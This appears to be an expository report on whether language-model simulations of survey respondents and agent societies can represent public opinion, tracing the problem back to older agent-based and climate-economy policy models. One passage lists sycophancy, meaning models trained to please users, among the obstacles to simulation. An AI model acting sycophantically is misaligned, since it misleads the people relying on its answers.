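# Can simulated populations of language-model agents stand in for public preferences?

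## What simulated publics are and what they are proposed for

A simulated public is a set of language-model outputs that someone presents as the views or behaviour of a population. In the simplest version, a researcher describes a few hundred or a few thousand people to a model, asks it the same question once for each description, and adds up the answers as a pollster would. Social scientists were trying this on American election surveys by 2022. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical look at the field, Recht (2026) found several startups and hundreds of research papers pursuing it.

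Whether a simulation can stand in for the people it imitates depends on what "standing in" means. Suppose a city is thinking of charging drivers to enter its centre on weekdays. A simulated public might predict what residents would say if a pollster rang them tomorrow, or what they would conclude after reading the traffic studies, listening to shopkeepers and arguing about it for a weekend. Or the council could count the simulation's output as the residents' voice in the decision.

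These claims need different support. An ordinary survey can check a prediction of what people say. Checking a prediction of what they would say after reflection requires bringing real people together to reflect, which happens far less often than polling. Accuracy alone can't settle whether a simulation may speak in place of residents who never agreed to it, because speaking for people isn't a prediction.

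### How a model answers as a persona

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term "silicon sampling", gives the example that "home" is more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". A persona, the description of a person that a researcher gives to a model, works the same way on a larger scale. The researchers wrote short first-person backstories from the records of real survey respondents, covering traits such as race, age, party and churchgoing. They ended each backstory with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to each candidate's name.

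They argued that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people contains many patterns of opinion, and that the right backstory selects among them. They called how closely those patterns match real groups "algorithmic fidelity". They claimed it for groups as a whole and explicitly did not claim that the model could reproduce a given individual.

Most current models have gone through post-training, in which developers shape a raw text predictor into an assistant, so researchers now tend to give them instructions. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gives a typical example. The prompt instructs the model to simulate one specific survey respondent, described only by four characteristics (for Americans, gender, age band, region and education), and to answer "based on what is typical and plausible" for such a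 person. Real people who share those four characteristics disagree about a great deal, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them the model should simulate.

### Building a silicon sample

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model generates from many personas, who do not interact. The personas should come from data about the real population, because the people whose writing fills the internet are a lopsided selection of it. Argyle and colleagues put the correction in one line of probability. If V is an answer and b a backstory, then

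P(V) = Σ P(V | b) × P(b), summed over all backstories b.

The model supplies P(V | b), the chance of each answer given the backstory. A census or a good survey supplies P(b), the share of the population that fits the backstory. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether the model gets P(V | b) right, which the formula does not ensure.

In the invented entry-fee example, three personas together represent the city's adults. The model receives each persona's description with the question "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre on weekdays?" and returns a probability for each option.

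| Persona | Share of adults | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter, 34, cycles to work | 30% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Electrician, 52, drives into the centre | 45% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Retired teacher, 71, takes the bus | 25% | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 42% | 45.5% | 12.5% |

The support figure is 0.30 × 70 + 0.45 × 20 + 0.25 × 48 = 42. A plain average of the three rows would instead put support ahead, 46% to 41%.

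The way the researcher reads off the answers also affects the result. Suppose the model has to pick one option per persona and always picks the most likely one. The renter and the teacher then support the fee, and the electrician opposes it. The total becomes 55% to 45% in favour, with nobody unsure, which reverses the majority even though the model's estimates are the same.

Repeated calls often don't fix this, though in principle the teacher should come out in favour 48 times in a hundred. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put the same question to the same persona 50 times, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In 57% of the persona-question pairs, they got the same answer every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. They trace much of the problem to post-training.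 In OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every intermediate stage, the mismatch between the requested and produced proportions grew at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Yet the models they tested could describe, in a single call, the distributions they failed to sample from.

Asking for probabilities is therefore the better way to estimate a total. But Doudkin points out that a real respondent ticks a box, which is different from stating a 48% chance of ticking it. A researcher who needs each person's choice still has to find a way to convert the probabilities into choices.

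Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe a full-scale version in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for the polling firm Verasight. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the records of the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and attached facts about each person's area, such as median income and past presidential vote. The survey doesn't ask about politics, so they used statistical models built on about 15,000 real interviews to fill in each persona's likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every option on 16 questions, and they weighted the results to match known population totals before comparing them with real polls. Going from 500 personas to 5,000 barely changed the error. Adding personas mostly repeats the model's mistakes, so it doesn't improve accuracy the way adding respondents to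 a human poll does by reducing random noise.

### Digital twins and agent societies

A digital twin simulates one real person, based on that person's interviews or earlier answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name, which holds over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. Researchers can build a twin from some of a person's answers and test it on others. Companies use the term more loosely. The title of Verasight's study calls its personas digital twins, but they are built from census records and estimated attitudes, which makes them a silicon sample in this report's terms.

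In an agent society the simulated people interact, so what each one does depends on the others. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, lists a simulation of social media with a million agents, each with memories and a choice of 21 actions. A silicon sample could estimate how many residents dislike the entry fee this week, while an agent society, if it worked, might show a protest starting among shopkeepers and spreading.

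### The levels at which a simulation can be right or wrong

"Accurate" can mean at least six things for a simulated public.

| Level | What has to match reality | In the entry-fee example |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | The result for the whole population | 42% support |
| Subgroups | The result within each group | Support among drivers, or among over-65s |
| Spread of answers | How much people differ, even within a group | Some electricians who drive in support the fee |
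| Individuals | Each simulated person's answer | Whether this electrician supports it |
| Effects of an intervention | How answers change when something else changes | How far support rises if the money pays for buses |
| Change through interaction | How people shift in response to one another | Whether support holds once neighbours start complaining |

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at another. A topline can be right because errors in different groups cancel out, and Morris and colleagues did find larger errors within parties than overall. Doudkin, who works at a company that builds simulations, asked models directly what share of the population would choose each option, without using personas. These estimates were closer to the published results than those from his panels of simulated respondents, who each picked an answer. Since a method can match the topline without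 simulating anyone, matching it doesn't show that a panel has simulated people.

Researchers have added finer tests, which matter to anyone who wants to explain opinions as well as count them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, check whether simulated links between traits and answers match real ones, for example whether open-mindedness is as strongly associated with spotting false claims in the simulation as it is among real people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) examines how answers to different questions are related across a whole simulated public.

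### The two main proposals

The more familiar proposal is to test policies. Before charging drivers, the city could put several versions of the fee to a simulated public, look for the groups that object, and see which changes win them over. Political campaigns have a similar interest, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Agent societies are meant to predict behaviour as well as opinion, such as who would change their commute and which shops would lose trade. Policy testing depends on the last two rows of the table, the effects of an intervention and change through interaction. Accuracy on toplines is weak evidence that a simulation can predict either.

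The other proposal is to use simulated publics to find values for AI systems. Developers have to decide how a system should act on questions where people disagree. There are too many of these questions to hold a public consultation on each, but a simulated public could in principle answer them all. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has proposed having models imitate citizens' deliberations for this purpose. A more modest version uses simulated people as a source of training data. The first sense of standing in is rarely enough here, since few people would want an AI system to follow the results of a snap poll. The proposal therefore needs a claim about reflection, authority, or both. Errors about small groups are also more serious in this use. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy varied between demographic groups, and they see this as a threat to "pluralistic alignment", the aim of having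 AI systems reflect the range of human values and not only the most common ones.

### Why people want them

The most obvious reason to use simulated respondents is cost. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on the model for one of their studies, while Morris and colleagues put the cost of their 15,000 human interviews at roughly $65,000 to $70,000. Simulated respondents also answer almost immediately and don't tire of long questionnaires.

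Human surveys have become harder to run. Morris and colleagues estimate that between 0.5% and 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Even a high-quality panel of recruited volunteers has a low response rate once recruitment is counted. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 86% among the members it invited in June 2026, but a cumulative rate of 3% after accounting for everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Low response biases results when the people who decline differ from those who answer, and pollsters already use statistical models to correct for that. Recht observes that this blurs the line between measuring opinion and forecasting it, and that a forecaster doesn't have to talk to anyone. Morris and colleagues call silicon samples "predictions, not measurements".

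Falling response rates are an argument for simulation, but they can also make simulations less representative. Models learn about public opinion partly from published polls, and the Verasight method needed thousands of new interviews. If the people who refuse surveys are missing from the data, they are likely to be missing from the simulation too.

Researchers also hope to simulate people whom surveys can hardly reach, such as elites, small minorities and people of the past (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). These are also the groups with the least human data to check the simulation against.

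### The optimistic research case

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the favourable view in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They concede that results had been limited and that few social scientists had adopted the method, but they argue that the obstacles can be overcome and that most studies had tried only a small fraction of the available remedies. Drawing on a review of 53 studies that compared models with human data, they point to some strong early results. In one, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.91 with the real average effects, after adjustment for sampling error.

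They sort the obstacles into five.

- **Diversity.** Models give answers that are too alike. In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20 and gain by going exactly one below their opponent, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people ranged widely around a median of 17.
- **Bias.** Models misrepresent particular groups. The remedy has to target inaccuracy, which differs from removing every stereotype: a simulation in which half of all chief executives were women would be fairer than the business world and wrong about it.
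- **Sycophancy.** Developers train assistants to please users, and real respondents are often less agreeable.
- **Alienness.** A model can match human answers by a process unlike human thought. One sign is that correlations between personality traits come out much stronger in models than in people.
- **Generalisation.** A simulation may work on familiar questions and fail on new ones, as when models did badly at predicting what people would pay for unusual flavours of toothpaste.

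For the first three, they offer fairly concrete fixes. Researchers can replace a brief demographic description with a long interview, ask the model to predict as an expert instead of playing the person, or train it further on human survey data. For alienness and generalisation, they put more hope in better theory, general progress in AI, and repeated testing on results that no model could have seen, preferably with predictions registered in advance.

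The evidence since then is mixed on whether progress in AI will make simulated publics more accurate. Morris and colleagues found that newer models did not reliably reduce their errors, and the findings of Jang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a better assistant can make it worse at sampling. Anthis and colleagues had anticipated that conflict. Recht, however, finds the whole enterprise baffling but grants that models are "excellent" at prediction, and cites new work in which they forecast the results of randomised trials published in 2026.

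For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations in pilot studies, to catch a confusing question or guess the size of an effect, and in exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm because a study with people comes next. They reject replacing human subjects entirely, and say they have not seen anyone in the field propose it. This part of their case is hard to fault, and even Hullman and colleagues, who are stricter, accept simulation as a way to choose which human study to run. They object when a researcher shows that a model matches people in one setting and then trusts it without correction in another, because even close agreement in the first does not rule out a systematic error in the second.

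That objection is strongest against the most ambitious use that Anthis and colleagues foresee, studies that are impossible with human subjects, such as a trial run of a large change in government policy. They suggest partly validating these studies by testing individual components of the social system with real people. The city could test how drivers respond to a price and how shopkeepers respond to a drop in trade. But those tests would not show how drivers and shopkeepers respond to each other, which is the reason for simulating the whole city.

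## How agent-based models were calibrated and tested before language models

The idea of consulting a simulated public is about sixty years older than the language models that now make it cheap. In 1959 the advertising man Ed Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York. In 1960 its social scientists, led by Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT and Robert Abelson of Yale, simulated the American electorate for the Democratic Party. Simulations of political decisions were fairly common at the time, according to *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015), but many later researchers treat this one as the field's beginning.

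### The simulated electorate of 1960

Pool and Abelson divided voters into 480 types, each a combination of region, city size, sex, race, socioeconomic status, party and religion. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) quotes one example, lower-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest. For each type, the computer stored figures on 52 political characteristics, such as past voting and opinions on particular issues.

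The figures came from national opinion polls going back to 1952, with answers from more than 100,000 voters according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). The team needed that many because a single poll of 1,500 people, spread over 480 voter types, leaves about three people in each type, while 100,000 leaves about two hundred. Pooling the polls relies on the assumption that a given type of voter thought much the same in 1952 as in 1960.

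The original proposal was even more ambitious. According to a passage by the historian Jill Lepore, reprinted on the history site Bunk, Greenfield and Pool imagined a candidate considering a strong civil rights speech in the deep South. Their model would predict what the speech would mean to each of 1,000 subgroups. Knowing how many members of each subgroup lived in each state, they could then add up the effect on the vote. Researchers now use the same weighted sum for silicon samples, with a language model in place of poll averages.

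In 1960, Pool and Abelson simulated how religion would affect the presidential vote. John F. Kennedy would be the first Catholic president, and his campaign wanted to know whether to play the subject down or to confront it and condemn the bigotry. The simulation treated this as a problem of cross-pressures. Party loyalty drew Protestant Democrats towards Kennedy while religion drew them away, and the reverse was true for Catholic Republicans. Pool and Abelson wrote equations for the different combinations of party and religion. As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of one type of Protestant Democrat had given anti-Catholic answers in earlier polls, the simulation would have moved about a fifth of that type's votes to Richard Nixon.

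They then compared this imaginary election, in which religion was a bitter issue, with Kennedy's current standing, and found the two were close. According to the company's report, quoted in Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), Kennedy had already lost most of the Protestant votes he could lose over religion, so he had little more to lose from an open fight. "The net worst has been done," the company told the campaign. It added that bitter attacks on his faith would win him some votes from Catholics and others who disliked prejudice.

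After the election the team ranked 32 states outside the South by simulated Kennedy vote and compared the ranking with the real one. The correlation was 0.82, which is respectable for a model built mostly on old polls. It means that the simulation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between states (0.82 squared is 0.67), not that 82% of the predictions were right. Nor does it reflect errors that are the same everywhere, so adding ten points to Kennedy's simulated vote in every state would not have changed it. Pollsters are judged on their error in the popular vote, and George Gallup came within 0.8 percentage points that year, as Time's *The Press Final Returns* reported in November. For a second simulation, of the 1964 election, Pool's team used equations for civil rights, nuclear responsibility and social welfare, and estimated each state's percentage instead of just a ranking,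 and the correlation rose to 0.90.

Neither number bears much on the campaign's question. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know what would happen if he confronted the issue and if he didn't, and the election could reveal only one of those outcomes. The match between states is evidence about topline results, but the advice depended on the effect of confronting the issue, which nobody could check.

### What the critics said

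The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. read the proposal before the simulation existed. He disliked the thought of political leaders checking their statements with a computer before making them, but he did not try to stop the project. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) recounts that when the public learned of the project after Kennedy's victory, almost everyone condemned it. People thought it unfair and perhaps sinister to sort voters like objects. In 1964 Eugene Burdick, a political scientist who had turned down an offer to join the company, published *The 480*, a novel warning of a politics run by such methods.

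Scholarly criticism was more technical. *Election Simulation* (1965) pointed out that the equation for Protestant Republicans took the 1956 vote as its base. Small choices like this are hard for a client to notice, but this one tilted the equation towards Nixon even before it accounted for religion, because Dwight Eisenhower had won by a landslide in 1956.

Lepore, who wrote a history of the company, considers most of its results common sense. The Catholicism finding was arguably an exception, since party professionals disagreed about it, but her complaint is reasonable to raise about any simulation. It is useful to compare a simulation's results with what an experienced campaign manager would have said at no extra cost.

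The company's later record is worse. It sold simulations and data analysis for advertising, traffic and, from 1966, the war in Vietnam, where most of its staff didn't speak the language and had no archive of old polls. The Pentagon ended its projects there, and the company closed in 1970. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) treats this as a forerunner of trouble with language models, because Simulmatics promised to model so many kinds of behaviour that it could rarely ground or test its predictions. The later work kept the method's reputation but lacked the 1960 simulation's narrow subject, large store of relevant interviews and result to check against.

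### Schelling's model of segregation

In an agent-based model, unlike in Simulmatics' simulation of voters, the simulated individuals interact. A modeller writes rules for the individuals, lets them act on one another and watches what pattern forms in the whole population. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) compares this with a flock of starlings, which moves like a single animal although each bird only responds to its neighbours. The paper traces the method in social science to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation.

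Orange and blue households are scattered at random on a large chessboard, with some squares left empty. A household stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are its own colour. Otherwise, it moves to an empty square that meets this condition. Every household is willing to be in the minority, so one might expect the board to stay mixed.

A blue household with two blue neighbours and four orange ones stays where it is, because two in six is exactly the third it requires. If one of the blue neighbours moves away for an unrelated reason, only one in five is blue, so the household leaves too, which may cause the next blue household to leave. Moves also affect the households at the destination. An orange household with two orange neighbours out of six stays until a blue household moves into the empty square beside it. Two in seven is less than a third, so the orange household leaves.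 After enough of these moves, the board settles into large blocks of one colour, far more divided than any single household required.

The model is a discovery about how preferences add up. It shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced the segregation in Chicago. Larooij and Törnberg make the general point that agent-based models give sufficient but not necessary explanations, because different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern.

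Rival models that produce the same segregation are easy to build, even if households have no preference about their neighbours. In one, a bank refuses to lend to blue households in half the districts. In another, there is no such bank, but blue households are poorer on average and prices vary by district. Maps of these two cities would look much like a map of the original, where neighbour preferences cause the segregation. The policies that follow from each model are different, however. For example, a ban on discriminatory lending would transform the city with the bank but have no effect on the original city.

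Critics say Schelling's model makes segregation look natural while leaving out structural racism, white flight and redlining, the practice of denying loans in particular neighbourhoods. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the model, but it is less fair to Schelling, who wrote at the start of his paper that organised discrimination and economic differences also cause segregation, and that he was setting them aside to study a third process.

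### How calibration works, and why it is hard

To model an actual city instead of a chessboard, a modeller has to choose numbers. Calibration means choosing them so that the model's output matches known data. *Model Capacity Frontier* (Zhao, Li and Shirado, 2026) gives an unusually clear example, a model of some 12,000 people leaving a football stadium after a university graduation. The paper starts by calibrating a conventional crowd model and later adds language-model agents.

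1. Write the rules. Each person takes the quickest route to a destination and walks at a preferred speed without colliding with anyone.
2. List the numbers that the rules leave open. Here there were seven, including the average walking speed, the delay before people leave and the space they keep when standing still.
3. Give each number a range, based on earlier research or separate measurements. The average walking speed had to lie between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second. Without such limits a modeller might get an excellent fit from a crowd of sprinters.
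4. Decide what the model has to match. Using video from the press box, they measured how many people were in one busy area over time, where in it they stood and which way they walked.
5. Run the model with many combinations of the seven numbers, repeating each one because chance affects every run, and calculate the errors. Keep the combinations that no other combination beats on every measure at once.

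The last step usually leaves several settings, since those that get the timing right may get the directions wrong. If the best settings all sit at the edge of a permitted range, the rules themselves may lack something that more tuning can't fix.

Zhao and colleagues filmed the ceremony in both 2025 and 2026 and judged each combination by whichever year it fitted worse. This guards well against settings that fit only the quirks of one crowd. It still isn't a test on fresh data, because they used both years for scoring, but testing against the 2027 ceremony would be.

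Even with only seven numbers to set, which is very few, trying ten values of each makes ten million combinations. With twenty numbers, the total has twenty zeros. Adding agents also increases the computation needed, because doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could interact. Modellers therefore test a small sample of the combinations and hope that nothing important lies outside it.

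Many of these models are also mathematically chaotic, so two runs that begin almost identically can end far apart. A modeller can run the model a thousand times and report the spread of outcomes, but there is only one real history to compare it with. If the real city's outcome falls within the spread, that is weak support for the model, and it becomes weaker as the spread widens.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can also overfit, matching almost any set of data, including the noise in it, and then failing on the next set. Rival explanations are a problem here too, because two quite different settings may fit the past equally well but predict different effects from a new policy, and the calibration data can't show which is right.

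Adding detail doesn't make a model easier to validate. In their *Reviews of Selected Books and Articles on Gaming and Simulation*, written for the Pentagon's research agency, Shubik and Brewer (1972) discussed a simulation of global war that could handle 25,000 aircraft, 3,500 targets and 31 kinds of bomb. They asked where the data to validate it would come from, and suggested that its size might be a sign of badly stated questions.

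### Kinds of validation

Validation means checking whether a model is accurate enough for its intended use. Larooij and Törnberg classify validation methods in two ways. Internal methods examine only the model, while external methods compare it with something outside it. Subjective methods rely on someone's judgement, while objective methods rely on measurement.

| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
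| Internal | Watching a run and judging whether the agents behave sensibly | Changing an input and measuring how far the output moves |
| External | Asking people whether they can tell the model's output from real behaviour | Comparing the output with real data, using statistical tests |

In the 1960s most political simulations were judged only by whether they seemed realistic. Pool himself worked on a simulation of how leaders process information in a crisis. It fed the same messages about the week before the First World War to a simulated Kaiser and a simulated Tsar, who ended the week attending to different events and holding different views of the other powers. The differences looked plausible to people who knew the history. But such people are also good at finding that history in ambiguous output, and a plausible result for a known crisis is not much evidence that the simulation would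 get an unfamiliar one right. Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies of language-model societies still rely on judgements of how believable the agents seem.

One of the earliest papers on validation recommended a stricter approach in stages. The modeller states the assumptions, tests as many as possible against evidence, and only then compares the whole model's behaviour with the real system. Testing the parts separately helps modellers choose between rival explanations. For example, two models may produce the same map of segregation, one from household preferences and the other from bank lending, but a survey of households and the bank's lending records can distinguish between them.

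The most useful idea in this literature is probably what the simulation researcher Robert Sargent calls "operational validity". A model has it if its output has "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" across the range of situations it is meant for. A model can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. The Simulmatics model was arguably valid for ranking northern states by their Kennedy vote, but the same equations were also used to choose between two speeches, a purpose for which their validity hadn't been demonstrated. Sargent's definition also doesn't require a model to be realistic in every respect. For example, a crowd model may ignore what people are thinking if its user only wants to know how wide to make the exits.

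### What modellers did about it

Ecologists, who build agent-based models of trees and animals, produced one of the better answers to the problem of rival explanations. Volker Grimm and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2005 as pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller compares the model with several patterns at once, preferably at different scales, and rejects any set of rules that fails on one of them. Each pattern alone may be easy to reproduce, but reproducing all of them with the same rules is much harder.

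Their example was a model of European beech forests. The modellers built it to reproduce both the patchwork of younger and older areas seen from above and the layers of foliage seen from the ground. They then checked it against features they had not used to build it, such as the ages of the canopy trees and the locations of very large old trees, and the model got these about right too. For Schelling's city, the extra patterns might include how often families move, how rents change when a district changes and who is turned down for a loan. The preference model and the lending model would soon give different results for these patterns.

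Researchers often couldn't tell what was in each other's models. Larooij and Törnberg report that attempts to replicate agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to come from software bugs. In 2006 Grimm and a large group of colleagues proposed a standard format for describing models, the ODD protocol ("overview, design concepts, details"). An author first states the model's purpose, what kinds of agents it contains and what happens in which order. The author then explains the ideas behind the design, such as how agents learn or what they can perceive, and finally gives the starting conditions, the input data and the full workings of each part. An ODD description doesn't make a model any better, but it lets other researchers rebuild the model and check whether it is sound.

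The third remedy is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs do. A well-known case is the analysis of CovidSim, Imperial College London's epidemic model, which helped persuade the British government to order a lockdown in March 2020. CovidSim simulates the spread of infection through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling et al., 2021) examined how the model's predictions changed when its inputs were varied within plausible limits.

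Edeling and colleagues found that CovidSim's output was most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and that the model magnified uncertainty about those inputs by up to 300%. Three parameters that nobody knew precisely in the spring of 2020 accounted for as much as two-thirds of the variation: how long people carry the virus before they become infectious, how long they take to isolate, and how well social distancing works.

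This lets researchers concentrate on measuring a handful of numbers and leave the other nine hundred or so alone. But the study also found that, even with the uncertainty in the inputs taken into account, the predictions differed systematically from the deaths that Britain recorded. Some of the error therefore lay in the structure of the model, or in the assumptions about what the government and the public would do, and better measurement of the inputs wouldn't fix it. Sensitivity analysis can show how much uncertainty about the inputs matters, but it can't show the effect of a mechanism that the modeller left out.

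The model could still be useful for the decision it informed. A government choosing whether to act may only need to know that doing nothing would be much worse, and a model can be right about that even if its estimate of deaths is wrong by a large factor. A prediction of the number of deaths needs a range, but in 2020 the public mostly heard single figures.

### The case for the models

Joshua Epstein, who helped to popularise agent-based modelling, thinks critics put too much weight on prediction. His short 2008 essay *Why Model?* lists sixteen other reasons for building a model. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, he pointed out, although geologists can't predict the day of the next one. A model can also help researchers decide which data to collect, limit outcomes to a plausible range or identify a trade-off. People who don't build an explicit model usually rely on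 an implicit one. Someone who expects a road charge to empty the shops, for example, has a theory of how drivers and shoppers behave, but hasn't written it down where others can check it.

This defends Schelling well, because his chessboard model helped people notice something they had missed, but it does little to defend anyone who sells forecasts or cites a simulation as the reason for a policy. Both uses are predictions, whatever the modeller calls them, and need the same evidence as any other prediction.

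Some agent-based models have now been tested on data that researchers held back when building them. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of the Austrian economy with agents for all its people and firms, and starting values from national accounts, the census and business records. The agents form expectations with simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past, rather than optimising. In the tests, the model's forecasts of growth and other totals were competitive with those of two standard tools, a statistical model that projects past relationships forward and the kind of theory-based model that central banks use. Economists at the Bank of Canada have since adapted the approach in a model called CANVAS, which the bank has used to support its projections.

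These are the strongest results from the older agent-based models. The models did well because official statistics supplied most of the numbers that other modellers have to guess, and because new economic data are published every quarter, so modellers find errors quickly. Modellers of public opinion on an untried policy have neither advantage.

Even these forecasts support only some uses of the model. Poledna and colleagues also applied it to the Austrian lockdown of 2020, but accurate forecasts in ordinary quarters are limited evidence for that use, because households and firms may abandon their old rules when a policy changes their situation (the Lucas critique). For example, an agent that expects next month to resemble last month represents a shopkeeper reasonably well in a normal year, but much less well in the week the government closes the shop.

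## How climate-economy and other policy models came to be over-trusted

For more than fifty years, governments have used large computer models to assess policy changes, and the record shows how people treat the numbers a simulation produces.

### Two early warnings

In 1972 a team at MIT published *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. The team's computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In the model, growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century if past trends continued.

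In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2015) objects that the argument leaves out prices. As copper runs short, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it and look for substitutes. The world may therefore stop using a resource without running out of it. He adds that the real prices of most resources fell over the following forty years. The fall in prices is evidence against the model's mechanism more than against its forecast, because the collapse it predicted wasn't due yet.

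Pindyck is more interested in why people believed the argument. It would have fitted on one page, where any economist could have found its flaws. But it was presented as a model that took a computer to solve, which he says gave it a "veneer of scientific legitimacy", and readers trusted equations that had little support.

In the 1960s, American cities paid for models that were supposed to predict land use, housing and traffic across a whole region, but the results disappointed urban planners. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), the planner Douglass Lee listed seven faults in these models. For example, they were designed to do too much at once, and they were so complicated that hardly anyone could understand how they produced their results. He advised planners to start from a particular problem and build only very simple models.

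### The Lucas critique

The economic forecasting models of the period were harder to dismiss because they forecast well in the short term. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas acknowledged this success but argued that it was no evidence that the models could compare policies.

An economic policy model consists of relations that economists estimate from past data, such as the relation between taxes and investment. Each relation summarizes many people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and so changes the relation. This does little harm in ordinary forecasting, because forecasters keep adjusting their equations. If an equation has predicted too much for several quarters, they lower its constant by the average error. They can't do this for a policy that hasn't started, because there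 are no errors to measure yet.

One of Lucas's examples is an investment tax credit, a discount on new machinery that a government offers in a slump and later withdraws. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected every tax change to last for ever. But a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year treats it as a sale, and buys machines now that it would have bought later. Lucas supposed that the credit is usually absent for five years and then available for one, and that firms know this. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, the ratio of the true response to the standard estimate is

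(1 + 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.85) / (0.14 + 0.15) ≈ 4.5.

The critique matters more in some cases than in others. Keynesian economists tested for such shifts in behaviour and doubted that they explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas thought economists had some chance of working out how people would respond to a policy if the government announced it as a rule and people understood it. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early attempt, which re-ran existing models of the American economy with expectations that adjust to the policy. Lucas concluded that officials who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

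A silicon sample depends on a similar relation, the chance of each answer given a persona, which the language model learned from text that people wrote under earlier policies. A driver who opposes an entry fee in the abstract may feel differently once the buses improve or the bills arrive. Still, a language model is less rigid than a 1970s investment equation, because a researcher can describe the new policy in the prompt and the training text includes accounts of how drivers elsewhere reacted to similar charges. The critique is a reason to test the model's predictions of how opinions will change separately, but it doesn't show that they must be wrong.

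### How DICE works

Integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate, have to describe conditions that nobody has experienced. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus of Yale developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe the 2023 version in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*.

The model moves forward five years at a time. Capital, labour and technology determine how much the world economy produces, and production causes emissions. Part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and that part grows as the land and oceans absorb less. The extra carbon dioxide warms the planet, by an eventual 3°C for each doubling of its concentration. Warming then destroys a fraction of output, while cutting emissions uses up another fraction:

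net output = (1 − cost of cutting emissions) × (1 − climate damage) × gross output.

People save or consume what is left. The model converts consumption into well-being, adds it up over all generations, giving later ones less weight, and searches for the path of emissions cuts that makes the total largest. Economists also use such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide in today's money.

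The damage step is the least secure. Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1% of output for 3°C of warming. A survey of published studies accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and those studies mostly leave out extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest. Another point comes from a study of tipping points. The remaining half point is the modellers' own judgement about what the studies missed.

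### Two damage functions that agree about mild warming

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, compared the damage function from an earlier version of DICE with one of his own. If C is the share of consumption that remains after warming of T degrees, the DICE function is

C = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)²]

and Weitzman's is

C = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754].

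At 3°C the squared term is 0.0215, so C is 1/1.0215 and the loss is about 2%. Weitzman's extra term adds only 0.0085, which brings the loss to about 3%. At 6°C the squared term is 0.086, which alone would give a loss of about 8%, but the extra term has grown to 0.913, so C is 1/1.999 and the loss is about 50%.

| Warming | Loss with the DICE function | Loss with Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
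| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 4°C | 4% | 9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

At 1.5°C the two functions differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. No economic statistics are precise enough to detect a difference that small, so we can't tell from experience of mild warming which function is more accurate.

Weitzman didn't claim to know the damages from extreme warming either. He chose losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C because they seemed more plausible to him, then solved for the parameters that produce them. He wrote that "all damage functions are made up," especially for extreme situations.

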